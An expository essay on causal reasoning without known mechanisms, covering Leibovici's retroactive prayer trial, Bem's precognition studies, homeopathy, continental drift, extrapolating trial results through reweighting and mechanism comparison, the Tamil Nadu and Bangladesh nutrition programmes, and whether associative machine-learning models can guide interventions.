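*Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes* (Leibovici, 2001) reported a randomised trial that seems to fit this description exactly. It covered all 3,393 adults found to have a bloodstream infection at an Israeli university hospital between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000, long after the patients had gone home or died, Leibovici divided them at random into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for the recovery of one group.

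In the prayer group, 475 of 1,691 patients had died in hospital (28.1%), compared with 514 of 1,702 in the other group (30.2%), a difference that chance could easily produce. But the prayer group had significantly shorter hospital stays (P = 0.01) and shorter fevers (P = 0.04). A P value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment does nothing. Leibovici concluded that doctors should consider using such prayers.

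The differences were small. In letters to the journal, Thornett, Hettiaratchy and Hemsley (2002), in *Effect of retroactive intercessory prayer*, pointed out that the median fever lasted two days in both groups and that a few very long stays in the control group seemed to have skewed the results. Andrade and Radhakrishnan (2009), in *Prayer and healing*, add that, because the records already existed, Leibovici could easily have checked whether the result held up by repeatedly dividing the patients again, with new prayers each time, which few real treatments allow.

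Such weaknesses would not normally justify dismissing a large randomised trial. The main reason to dismiss this one is that the prayer came years after the events it was supposed to change. Leibovici apparently agreed. Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Divine intervention?*, quote his later comment that if the probability before a trial is "infinitesimally low", the results will not really change it and nobody should run the trial. He called his own article a "non-study". It had appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which traditionally includes jokes.

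Some reviewers took Leibovici's study seriously. Their systematic review of ten prayer trials included it without mentioning that the prayers were retroactive. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the study carried 75% of the weight in the analysis of deaths and helped make the combined result statistically significant. The reviewers called for more research. Reviewers who judge a trial by its design alone can end up giving a study like this that much influence.

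Jørgensen and colleagues also describe a trial in which women having fertility treatment were about twice as likely to become pregnant if strangers abroad prayed for them (50% against 26%). The senior author later withdrew his name, and another author went to prison for fraud. This shows why the possibility of fraud should be considered, though it doesn't prove that anyone invented the results. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of fraud matters a great deal when the rival explanation is a miracle, though it would hardly matter if the rival explanation were a promising drug.

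Williamson uses Leibovici's trial to argue against the evidence hierarchies of evidence-based medicine. A reviewer who strictly followed such a hierarchy would have to accept the trial's reported effect, whereas Williamson rules it out on the basis of established science. He prefers this to a Bayesian calculation because critics can always call the starting probability subjective.

That complaint about the exact number is fair, but it matters little here. If the starting probability were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, Leibovici's trial would raise it to about 16 in 100,000, which is still too low to change what anyone should do. Williamson's method requires a similar judgement, because reviewers have to decide how firmly science excludes a mechanism. Reviewers who use the calculation at least have to state how confident they are.

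### Precognition and homeopathy

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants that seemed to show that people can sense future events. In one, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer chose the position at random only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right about 53% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments produced statistically significant results.

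If chance were the only alternative, these results would be overwhelming evidence for precognition. Eight successes and one failure, each with 80% power, would turn odds of one in a million into odds of about 900 to 1 in its favour. Few psychologists accepted that conclusion, and many decided instead that something was wrong with their field's methods. Researchers who can choose when to stop collecting data, or which comparisons to report, will get significant results much more than 5% of the time even when there is no real effect.

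Later experiments supported the sceptics. In 2012 Jeff Galak and colleagues reported seven attempts to repeat Bem's memory experiments, with a total of 3,289 participants, and found no effect. In 2023 a group of laboratories published a repeat of the curtain experiment, using methods they had fixed in advance. Participants were right in 49.9% of nearly 38,000 guesses. With that many guesses, chance would rarely move the figure by more than half a percentage point, so a true rate of 53% would have been obvious.

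Homeopathy is a slightly different case because chemistry does not rule out an effect from every homeopathic product. Homeopaths dilute a substance repeatedly, often by a factor of 100 at each step. Twelve such steps dilute it by a factor of 10²⁴. A mole of any substance contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so even if homeopaths started with a mole, they should expect less than one molecule to remain. Many remedies go through 30 steps. But less dilute products may contain enough of the substance to affect the body.

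For the most dilute homeopathic remedies to work, the water would have to preserve some trace of the substance and pass on its healing effect. But chemists know of nothing in water that could do this, and the bonds between its molecules rearrange within trillionths of a second. When Samuel Hahnemann developed homeopathy in the 1790s, nobody knew how many molecules a drop of medicine contained. At that time homeopathy merely lacked a known mechanism, and the strongest objection to it could not be made until the nineteenth century.

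Williamson notes that, for some homeopathic treatments, the only published studies are positive. A reviewer who looked only at those studies would have no reason to call the evidence mixed. Evidence on homeopathy as a whole is also relevant, because the same implausible mechanism would have to explain every success. In 2015 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council concluded that there was no reliable evidence that homeopathy is effective for any health condition.

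### Mobile phones and cancer

The evidence on mobile phones was much harder to judge. In Williamson's account of the evaluation by IARC, the cancer agency, the largest study found that certain cancers were more common among people who spent the most time on calls, and a large Swedish study also found a correlation. Because there was only weak evidence of a mechanism, IARC thought the most likely explanation was chance or bias. In 2011 it classified the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic", which leaves open whether they cause cancer.

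Phones cannot cause cancer by the most familiar route, which is breaking chemical bonds in DNA as X-rays can. A single photon from a phone has hundreds of thousands of times too little energy. But some things cause cancer without breaking DNA directly. Radio waves also heat tissue slightly, and researchers have looked for other effects on cells. A sceptic in 2011 could therefore argue that researchers had searched for a mechanism and found little, but not that the laws of physics ruled one out.

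Research since then has mostly weakened the case against phones. A 2024 review of human studies, commissioned by the World Health Organization, concluded that using a mobile phone probably does not increase the risk of brain cancer. The animal evidence is less reassuring. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program reported more heart tumours in male rats after high whole-body exposure, but no clear increase in female rats or in mice. If the doubts about phones had rested only on the lack of a mechanism, the rat study might have made the claim credible again. The human studies are a better reason for doubt than the missing mechanism, because they directly examine whether phone users get more cancer.

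### Continental drift

Scientists have also been wrong to reject claims that seemed to have no possible mechanism. The most famous example is continental drift. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He claimed both that this movement had happened and that it had caused the patterns geologists saw, and the dispute raised the same question of whether a missing mechanism counts against a claim.

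O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, describes Wegener's evidence. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. A mountain range in South Africa seems to continue across the Atlantic, south of Buenos Aires, and ancient rocks in Brazil match those in west Africa. Fossils of the fern *Glossopteris* occur across the southern continents and in India, generally above glacial deposits. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges and lines of print both match.

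He also made serious mistakes. He thought glacial deposits in Europe and North America had once been connected, which would make the North Atlantic only a few million years old. One critic called the supposed connection "ludicrous".

Wegener thought of the continents as blocks of light rock ploughing through the denser rock of the ocean floor. He suggested that the tidal pull of the sun and moon moved them west, and that a force due to the Earth's rotation moved them towards the equator. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. He also argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to push through. Other critics noticed that Wegener contradicted himself, because he needed the ocean floor to be soft enough to let the continents pass but hard enough to crumple their front edges into mountains.

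The critics were right about the forces, but this refuted only Wegener's explanation of the movement. In 1929 he admitted he had no satisfactory explanation, writing that "The Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (reproduced in Today in Science History). The South African geologist Alexander du Toit thought geologists could accept drift without knowing its cause, since they already accepted repeated ice ages whose cause was also unknown.

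Jeffreys's argument about rock strength was more threatening because it would have ruled out any version of drift in which continents push through the ocean floor. Earthquake waves travel through the Earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid. But as the historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*, geologists already had evidence that rigid rock can flow if the pressure lasts long enough. Scandinavia had been rising slowly since its ice sheet melted, so the material underneath must have been moving. The British geologist Arthur Holmes argued in 1929 that heat from radioactive elements drives slow currents in the layer below the crust, and that these currents carry the continents along. He estimated their speed at about 5 centimetres a year, and geologists now put it at 3 to 10.

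Oreskes therefore rejects the usual story that geologists dismissed drift because it lacked a mechanism. Many geologists read Holmes's papers, but American opposition did not soften. She blames other commitments, including a dislike of scientists who started with a theory and then gathered evidence for it, and a model of the Earth's crust that had worked well in the United States but did not fit drift. O'Hara still lists the missing force among the main objections, and suggests that Holmes may have won little support because his argument was only partly quantitative. Both accounts may be right, because critics did complain that there was no mechanism, but many also had other reasons to oppose drift, so a plausible mechanism was not enough to change their minds.

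New evidence that the continents had moved finally did so. When lava cools, iron-rich minerals in it record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. If I is the angle between the recorded field and the horizontal, the latitude θ at which the rock formed is given by:

tan θ = ½ tan I

A rock with an angle of 49°, for example, formed at a latitude of about 30°. In the 1950s geophysicists used such measurements to trace the magnetic pole's apparent position over time. Rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths, which made sense if the two continents had moved relative to each other. Indian rocks implied that India had travelled 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres north.

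Geophysicists then found stripes of alternating magnetism in the ocean floor, as expected if new floor formed at underwater ridges and spread outwards while the Earth's field repeatedly reversed. By 1968 they had combined these findings into the theory of plate tectonics, in which continents ride on large moving plates instead of ploughing through the ocean floor. Jeffreys was still not convinced in 1976. The magnetic measurements from land had supported drift without explaining it, but the stripes both supported it and helped show how it happens.

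### Was it reasonable to reject drift in 1930?

Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, use Bayes' theorem to argue that it was not. They start by giving drift a probability of only 5%, then estimate how much likelier each piece of evidence was if drift was true:

| Evidence around 1930 | Chance if drift is true | Chance if it is false |
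|---|---|---|
| Signs of past climates that don't fit present latitudes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Similar fossils on separate continents | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks across the Atlantic | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct measurement of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Success of the rival model of the crust | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Together these make the evidence 81 times more likely if drift is true than if it is false, which raises the probability of drift from 5% to 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that geologists had enough evidence to accept drift, or at least to take it seriously.

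The calculation depends heavily on their estimates. If the climate, fossil and rock evidence were each 3 times more likely under drift, instead of 9 times, the final probability would be only about 14%. They also treat the pieces of evidence as roughly independent, but a geologist who thought that land bridges had once joined the continents could have explained both the similar fossils and perhaps some of the matching rocks that way. The result better supports their more modest conclusion, since even 14% would have been a good reason to keep investigating, but it does not show that every sceptic was irrational.

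### Hill's caution and the tomato effect

Hill distinguished between a claim that current knowledge can't explain and one that conflicts with what is known. His 1965 lecture listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal, including whether the supposed cause was biologically plausible. Plausibility helps, he said, but it is "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because it depends on the biological knowledge of the day. When the surgeon Percivall Pott noticed in the eighteenth century that chimney sweeps often developed cancer of the scrotum, no biological knowledge supported or contradicted his observation. The same was true of the first evidence, in the twentieth century, that rubella in pregnancy harms the baby.

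Hill's next item was coherence, meaning that a causal claim should not "seriously conflict" with well-known facts about the disease. Pott's claim passed this test because nothing then known about cancer ruled out soot as a cause, but the claim about retroactive prayer fails it. Hill did not treat any of the nine items as an absolute requirement, however, and he did not say how to decide when a conflict is serious.

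Doctors have often treated an unexplained effect as an impossible one. *The Tomato Effect* (Goodwin and Goodwin, 1984) defines its title as the rejection of an effective treatment because it does not "make sense" in light of accepted theories. The name comes from the colonial Americans who refused to eat tomatoes because the plant belongs to the same family as deadly nightshade, even though the French and Italians were eating them in growing quantities without obvious harm. The paper's medical examples are colchicum for gout, and gold and high-dose aspirin for rheumatoid arthritis. While doctors neglected colchicum, they mainly treated gout with purgatives, which fitted their theories better.

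Goodwin and Goodwin thought that Hydergine, a dementia drug, might be a modern case. Doctors first believed it worked by increasing blood flow to the brain, and many lost interest when studies in the 1960s found no such increase. But by 1984 more than 20 placebo-controlled trials had reported improvements in memory and behaviour. Goodwin and Goodwin were right that disproving one mechanism did not refute those trials. But the drug may have been a poor example, since a trial published in 1990 found that it did not help patients with Alzheimer's disease.

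### How could anyone have told the cases apart?

People judging Wegener's claim in 1930, before plate tectonics succeeded, could still ask whether the objection ruled out every possible mechanism or only the one he had proposed. Jeffreys's calculation ruled out tides and the Earth's rotation, much as the studies of blood flow ruled out one explanation of Hydergine. The objection to retroactive prayer is much broader, because any mechanism would have had to change a fever that had ended years earlier.

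They could also ask whether anyone had tested the supposed obstacle under the relevant conditions. Geophysicists knew that the Earth was rigid during the few minutes of an earthquake, but continental drift required it to flow over millions of years, and Scandinavia's slow rise after its ice sheet melted was evidence that it could. Scientists who thought that no bacterium could live in stomach acid were also relying on a general expectation, which examining ulcer patients could overturn. By contrast, countless experiments and everyday observations fit the rule that causes come before their effects.

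This also suggests where a starting probability might come from. Suppose a geologist in 1930 was 95% sure that the Earth was too rigid for drift, but would have given drift a 50% chance if it wasn't. The starting probability is then 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. The rest of the evidence would raise it to about two-thirds on Fano and Macchia's estimates, and to about 7% on the more cautious ones. For retroactive prayer, someone might allow a one in 100,000 chance that causes can act backwards in time and, if they can, a one in ten chance that a short prayer shortens a fever, which gives a starting probability of one in a million. These figures are rough guesses, but they differ so much that even large errors would leave drift far more credible than the prayer.

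It also helps to consider what people would have to believe if they rejected the claim. Anyone who rejected Leibovici's result only had to believe that a random division of patients had produced two slightly different groups, which is common. Doctors who rejected Semmelweis's claim about hand-washing had to find another reason why deaths fell so sharply when it began. Geologists who rejected continental drift had to explain how the same fern came to grow on continents separated by oceans. Many of them proposed land bridges that had since sunk. There was no independent evidence for such bridges, and light continental rock should not sink into the denser ocean floor, so critics who objected that Wegener had no workable mechanism often preferred an explanation with the same problem.

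## Can a causal finding be applied to new cases without knowing the mechanism?

A trial can show that a treatment works in its participants and still be a poor guide to its effects in other people. Trials often leave out patients who are very young, very old, very ill or pregnant, but doctors may still want to treat such patients based on the results. This is extrapolation, or applying a causal finding to people, places or conditions that nobody studied. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the groups within a trial similar to each other, apart from chance differences, but doesn't make them resemble patients outside the trial.

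A causal finding may not hold in new cases because the effect can depend on conditions, such as a patient's age or diet, that may be different there. A medical prediction model that did well at one hospital can fail at another for similar reasons, and an AI model may act differently outside its tests. Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many puzzles in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

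### Repeating the study

In *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, Broadbent says that repeating the study on the people who might receive the treatment avoids the question of extrapolation instead of answering it, because researchers then no longer need to extrapolate to them. Repeating the study is also not always possible, since nobody can run a trial on people who will be patients in twenty years. Even when the participants belong to the population of interest, as Marmot's civil servants belonged to the population of Britain, they differ from everyone else in it, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

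Investigators can sometimes extrapolate without knowing anything about the mechanism. If they choose participants at random from everyone they hope to treat, the average effect in the trial should match the average in that population, apart from chance variation. Few trials recruit this way, partly because people have to volunteer, and volunteers often differ from the rest of the population. The population may also change after the trial ends.

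When investigators can't choose participants this way, Broadbent thinks that knowing the mechanism usually makes extrapolation safer, because they can then tell which differences are relevant. He says, for example, that because we know how paracetamol relieves pain, we can tell whether it will do so in a wide range of circumstances. Paracetamol is an odd example, because pharmacologists still disagree about how it relieves pain. Doctors expect it to work on new patients mainly because it has worked on so many others. But they know how the liver breaks it down and that one of the products is toxic, so they are careful about giving it to people with liver disease. Knowing part of what a drug does can therefore show where extrapolation is risky, even if the mechanism behind its benefit remains uncertain.

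### Reweighting a result

If researchers know which feature of the patients changes the effect, they may be able to correct for it. Suppose that half of all patients recover from an illness without treatment, whatever their age. A drug raises the recovery rate to 60% among the young and 52% among the old, so it adds 10 percentage points in one group and 2 in the other. The average benefit depends on the mix of ages:

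- in a trial that is 80% young: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points
- in a population that is 20% young: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points

The trial was perfectly sound, but anyone who expected 8.4 points in the older population would overestimate the benefit by more than double.

Judea Pearl and another computer scientist, Elias Bareinboim, have worked out when a correction of this kind is valid. In the simplest case, their formula is:

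P∗(y | do(x)) = Σₐ P(y | do(x), a) × P∗(a)

- P∗(y | do(x)) is the probability of the outcome in the new population if everyone there received treatment x.
- P(y | do(x), a) is the probability of that outcome among trial participants in age group a who received x.
- P∗(a) is the share of the new population in that age group.

With the drug, the recovery rate across the two age groups is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 52% = 53.6%, which is 3.6 points higher than the 50% rate without it.

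The formula doesn't describe how the drug works, but researchers need to know about the mechanism when they choose what to reweight by, because the formula is correct only if people of the same age respond alike in both populations. Suppose the drug adds 12 points, but only in people with a certain liver enzyme. Five-sixths of the young people in the trial had the enzyme, compared with one-sixth of the old, which is why the benefits were 10 and 2 points. In the new population, half of each age group has it. The true benefit there is 6 points, but reweighting by age still gives 3.6. Researchers who knew about the enzyme would reweight by that instead and get 6.

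Reweighting by the wrong variable can also spoil a result that needed no correction. Suppose that every young person in the trial owned a smartphone and no old person did, so the drug seemed to add 10 points for owners and 2 for everyone else. A second population has the same mix of ages as the trial, and the same share of each age group has the enzyme, but phones cost more there and only 40% of people own one. Reweighting by phone ownership predicts a benefit of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 points, though the true benefit is still 8.4. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with an example in which language skills merely reflect a person's age. Researchers can't tell from the trial data alone whether phones, age or enzymes matter, so they need some knowledge of what produces the effect.

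The formula also doesn't work for groups missing from the trial. If nobody over 80 took part, there is no recovery rate to reweight for that group.

### When the same condition works differently

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that reweighting adjusts only for differences between populations in how common some feature is. They can also differ in how that feature changes the effect, or in whether the cause is connected to the outcome.

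His example is extra teaching for pupils who are falling behind. In one place, it helps them review what they learned in class, so they gain more from school. In another, classmates look down on anyone who needs it, and the pupils lose confidence and do worse in tests. Let W be the weekly hours of extra teaching, and suppose a year of school raises test scores by β + γW points. With β = 2, γ = 1 and an average of 3 hours, pupils in the first place gain 5 points on average. If pupils in the second place receive 4 hours, reweighting predicts a gain of 6 points. But if stigma makes γ = −1 there, their scores fall by 2 points.

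Reweighting therefore assumes that γ is the same in both places. Khosrowi thinks econometricians often have no evidence for this, and that when they don't, they extrapolate in the hope that it is true.

### A nutrition programme in two countries

In 1980 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu began a programme to reduce malnutrition among young children. At village centres, which eventually numbered about 9,000, local women weighed children aged 6 months to 3 years every month, advised their mothers on feeding, and gave extra food to children who were severely malnourished or had stopped growing properly. About 77% of eligible children enrolled, according to the World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994). Malnutrition fell steadily, and the evaluators attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in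 the same areas. The estimate is rough because they had no clean comparison areas, but Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, still counts the programme among the very few in the world that have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period.

The World Bank then used the Tamil Nadu programme as the model for a project in Bangladesh, which it approved in 1995. The project aimed to cut severe malnutrition among children under two by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%, targets similar to those the Tamil Nadu programme had nearly met. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), many people took part, but the effect on nutrition was well below target. Pregnant women gained as much weight as planned, but so did women in the comparison areas, so little of the gain could be attributed to the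 project.

Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie made this case well known in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They argue that a cause rarely produces its effect alone. It needs what they call supporting factors, and a policy that worked in one place will work in another only if those factors are present there too. Advice to a mother can improve her child's diet only if she decides what the child eats. In Bangladesh, husbands and mothers-in-law often shared that decision. Extra food also helps only if the family doesn't then feed the child less at home. The evaluators thought this was probably uncommon in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh they recommended that the programme try harder to discourage it, at least among pregnant women.

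A single supporting factor can make a large difference to the result. Suppose that 80% of mothers in both places learn what to feed their children. If 90% of those mothers control the child's food in one place, the advice can change the diets of 72% of children there. If only 30% do in the other, it can change the diets of 24%, a third of the first figure, even though the teaching is equally good.

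Cartwright and Hardie conclude that planners had described the cause too narrowly. "Educating mothers reduces malnutrition" was true in Tamil Nadu but not a good guide to what would happen in Bangladesh, whereas "educating whoever controls the child's food reduces malnutrition" might have held in both. To see this, planners needed to know the steps from a lesson to a change in what the child ate, and who was responsible for each, but they didn't need to understand the biology of growth.

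The mother-in-law explanation is plausible but not proven. It came partly from project workers and local women, who told the evaluators that the advice should have reached other family members, and nobody tested it by comparing households. Another problem was that more than 40% of the children in the Bangladeshi feeding programme were not malnourished, because the rules admitted any child whose growth had slowed. Tamil Nadu had a similar rule, however, so this alone may not explain the difference. An earlier World Bank study had attributed Bangladesh's malnutrition mainly to poverty, which advice cannot cure. British aid officials had asked for a better understanding of the causes before anyone designed a large project, and their request looks sensible whichever explanation is right.

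### The extrapolator's circle

If extrapolation requires knowing that two populations are alike in the relevant ways, researchers need a way to find that out. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats and researchers want to know whether it also causes cancer in people. To rely on the rat studies, they must show that the chemical acts similarly in both species. But if showing this requires them to find out first whether it causes cancer in people, they no longer need the rat studies. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

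Steel's solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to compare only part of the mechanism. Researchers first learn in detail how the cause works in the animal. They then compare animals and people at the stages where they are most likely to differ. If every route from the cause to the effect passes through one late stage, researchers may need to check only that stage. If changing the cause affects that stage in people as it does in the animal, any differences at earlier stages have not blocked the cause's influence.

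His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on stored food. It causes liver cancer in rats, but mice are highly resistant because their bodies quickly neutralise the harmful compound that the liver makes from it. People who had eaten contaminated food also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers could study how human cells process aflatoxin without giving it to anyone and waiting for tumours. The results suggested that people resemble rats in the relevant respects, which strengthened the case that aflatoxin was causing some of the human cancers.

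The shortcut works only if all of the chemical's effects on the cancer pass through the late stage. If the chemical also protected people by a separate route, a comparison at that stage would miss it, just as front-door adjustment misses any path that avoids the tar. Researchers must also have reason to think that the last step, from the late stage to the cancer, is similar in both species. Some critics therefore doubt that Steel has avoided the circle even in the aflatoxin case. He seems to have shown at least that the circle is not inevitable, because cell experiments can reveal a similarity without being enough on their own to establish the cause in people.

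Khosrowi sees a bigger difficulty with new policies. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin, so researchers had human data to examine. Suppose that free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and another country is considering the same policy. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Existing surveys of the second country can't show what share of the nets people would hang up, because nobody there has one yet. Handing some out would answer the question, but that would be a new trial rather than an extrapolation.

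He suggests looking for other kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. The answers may be unreliable, since people who want a free net have a reason to promise to use it properly. But learning that a village lives by fishing might at least help planners notice a problem they could not have found in the results from the first country.

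### From animals to people

Williamson argues that the Russo-Williamson thesis explains when extrapolation is justified. On his account, researchers should first establish the causal claim in a population they can study well, then show that the new population has a mechanism that is similar in the respects that matter. Together with any direct evidence they have about the new population, this may be enough to establish the correlation there too.

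He prefers this to an approach he associates with evidence-based medicine, in which researchers combine strong trials in one population with weaker studies in another whose results are merely consistent with the trials. A weak study may be consistent with a large effect, a small effect or no effect, so it does little to show that the populations are alike.

Several decisions by IARC, the cancer agency, fit Williamson's account. No study had compared people's exposure to benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and tobacco smoke, with their rates of cancer. But IARC accepted that the chemical causes cancer in people, because the animal evidence was excellent and the mechanism appeared to be similar in humans. It reached the opposite decision about d-limonene, a substance in citrus peel that causes cancer in male rats, because it does so through a protein that only male rats have.

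Williamson adds that researchers must compare everything that bears on the outcome, including anything that might cancel the effect. In the early twentieth century, Nikolaj Anitschkow showed that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, and that the mechanism also occurs in people. But rats and some other animals that are not strict plant-eaters did not develop the disease on the same diet, which suggested that something in their bodies counteracted it. People might have had the same protection, so Williamson thinks scientists were right not to treat the rabbit experiments as conclusive for people.

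### How partial knowledge can mislead

Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson are sceptical about using mechanisms to extrapolate. They object that researchers usually understand mechanisms only partly, and have often studied them under laboratory conditions that don't hold elsewhere. A drug can even have opposite effects in different settings.

IARC's assessments of DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, show how serious this problem can be. By 1982 scientists had established that DEHP causes cancer in animals. In 2000 IARC lowered its rating of the danger to people, because new research suggested that the liver tumours in rats and mice arose through a process that doesn't matter in humans. In 2011 it raised the rating again, after researchers found other routes to cancer, some of which apply to people. The first discovery about the mechanism was correct but incomplete, and it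 made the danger seem confined to rodents.

The case shows, as Williamson argues, that IARC's verdicts follow the evidence about mechanisms. It also supports his critics, because that evidence was misleading for eleven years. Williamson replies that researchers can sometimes show that two mechanisms are similar without knowing either in detail. For example, a chemical that causes cancer in many distantly related species is more likely to cause it in humans. He also cites the philosopher Francesco Guala's work on auctions for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Guala argues that economists could apply laboratory findings to these auctions while leaving large parts of the mechanism as a black box, provided they had good reason to think those parts were the same in both settings.

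This reply is sensible, but anyone who gives it concedes much of the black box stance. Researchers need evidence that nothing relevant differs, and details of the mechanism are only one source of that evidence. Direct evidence from the new population can also outweigh a supposed similarity. In 1987 IARC thought that acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical that causes cancer in rats, probably caused it in people too. Later human studies suggested that smoking explained the apparent link, and IARC lowered the chemical's rating.

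DiMarco gives a different reason for caution in *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation* (2021). Filling in the steps between a cause and its effect makes the claim easier to understand, but it may mislead scientists about how well the relationship holds when conditions change. DiMarco calls this mistake "wishful intelligibility" and concludes that a black-box explanation is sometimes preferable.

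The Bangladesh project may be an example. Its planners had a clear story in which advice changes what mothers know, knowledge changes how they feed their children, and better feeding helps the children grow. Each step sounds reasonable, which could easily have made the plan seem safe to copy, but the plan works only where every step holds. If a plan has four steps and each holds in 90% of places, independently of the others, all four hold in only about 66%. Listing the steps doesn't make the plan any less reliable, and it gives planners something to check, but they may take the list as a reason not to check.

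### Models of the process

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks researchers have become too content with black boxes. In his 2025 blog post *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important*, he recalls learning in 1985 that a randomised experiment can measure an effect without any account of the mechanism. He still accepts this, but now believes such a measurement is rarely useful by itself. Most effects are small, so data alone seldom determine their size precisely. Researchers also nearly always want to apply their findings to people outside the study and to know how the effect varies. When a black-box experiment does reveal a clear effect, they will want to understand it before going further.

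One of Gelman's examples is a model of how a drug moves through the body. In a simple version, a patient receives a drug at a steady rate and the kidneys remove it. The concentration in the blood settles at the rate of supply divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood the kidneys clear of the drug each hour. A patient who receives 60 milligrams an hour and clears 6 litres an hour ends up with 10 milligrams per litre. If kidney disease halves the clearance, the same dose produces 20 milligrams per litre, which might be dangerous. The model predicts that halving the dose would bring the concentration back to 10 milligrams per litre.

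The model's prediction applies even if the trial excluded everyone with kidney disease, a case reweighting can't handle. But the model predicts only the concentration. Doctors still have to assume that 10 milligrams per litre is as effective and as safe in someone with damaged kidneys as it was in the trial. A correct prediction about an intermediate step doesn't guarantee the outcome. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, encainide and flecainide reduced extra heartbeats as expected, but patients taking them were more likely to die than patients taking a placebo.

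Gelman accepts some use of black-box experiments to screen many drugs, genes or policies for clear effects that deserve closer study. His argument is also more about whether black-box findings are useful than whether they are warranted. A trial can justify the claim that a drug helped the participants even if nobody can yet say whom else it will help.

Models of the process are especially useful when treating one person affects others. If insecticide on bed nets kills mosquitoes, neighbours without nets get fewer bites too. A trial that gives nets to one household in ten will then understate their benefit, because the comparison households are partly protected. It also can't show directly what would happen if every household had nets. A model of how mosquitoes breed, bite and die can estimate that, though the estimate could be badly wrong if the mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide.

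## Can a model that learns only associations guide decisions?

A pharmacologist modeling how the kidneys clear a drug starts from knowledge of the body, but machine learning usually starts from records of past cases. To predict which pneumonia patients will die, for example, engineers choose a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and give a computer the records of thousands of earlier patients. The computer calculates each patient's risk of death, compares it with what happened, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers test the model on patients whose records weren't used to fit it.

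Some of the resulting models are simple enough for people to read. A simple model adds or subtracts a fixed amount of risk for each fact about a patient, such as age or asthma, and anyone can look up the amounts. A deep neural network instead passes the facts through many layers of calculation, each mixing the results of the layer before. It may have billions of parameters, hardly any of which correspond to something a doctor would recognise. The model is opaque because engineers can print out every number and still be unable to say why one patient scored higher than another.

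### The mechanism in the world and the mechanism in the model

"Black box" can refer to an unknown mechanism in the world or in a model. When Peto wrote of treating diseases as black boxes, he meant that investigators did not need to know how tobacco smoke produces tumours. People who call a neural network a black box usually mean that they don't know how it gets from its inputs to its output.

Someone can understand how a model works without understanding what it models, and vice versa. Anyone can follow the model "Raki goes cloudy when someone adds water", but it leaves out the oil droplets that make the drink cloudy. A program that plays Go can be opaque even though its designers know every rule of the game. In *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, Alex Broadbent and the philosopher Thomas Grote (2022) note that people may be unable to explain why even a very simple model predicts well if nothing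 connects its workings to what happens in patients. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one may therefore leave doctors knowing no more about the disease.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but nobody can prevent the storm by pushing the needle back up. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm. Suppose that the pressure is low on 20% of days, that storms follow on 70% of those days and 5% of the others, and that the needle always shows the pressure correctly. Then:

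- P(storm | needle low) = 70%
- P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%

Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't change the weather, so the chance of a storm afterward is still 18%, the share of all days that have storms. A model fitted to barometer records would predict 70%, which is right as long as nobody touches the needle. More records would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 18%.

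Medical records raise the same difficulty. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019), in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right*, point out that an earlier stay in hospital may help predict which heart patients will die, but nobody would try to save lives by keeping patients out of hospital. They also note that among babies with low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die. The usual explanation is that smoking itself lowers birthweight, while small babies of non-smokers more often have some other, more dangerous problem. An algorithm that automatically adjusted for birthweight, which an expert would know not to do, could therefore suggest that smoking protects small babies.

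The expert needs causal knowledge to avoid this mistake, but may not need to know the mechanism. As Hernán and colleagues say, randomised trials can measure an effect even when nobody knows what produces it. So someone can reject the mechanistic stance and still deny that a model fitted to hospital records shows what a treatment will do.

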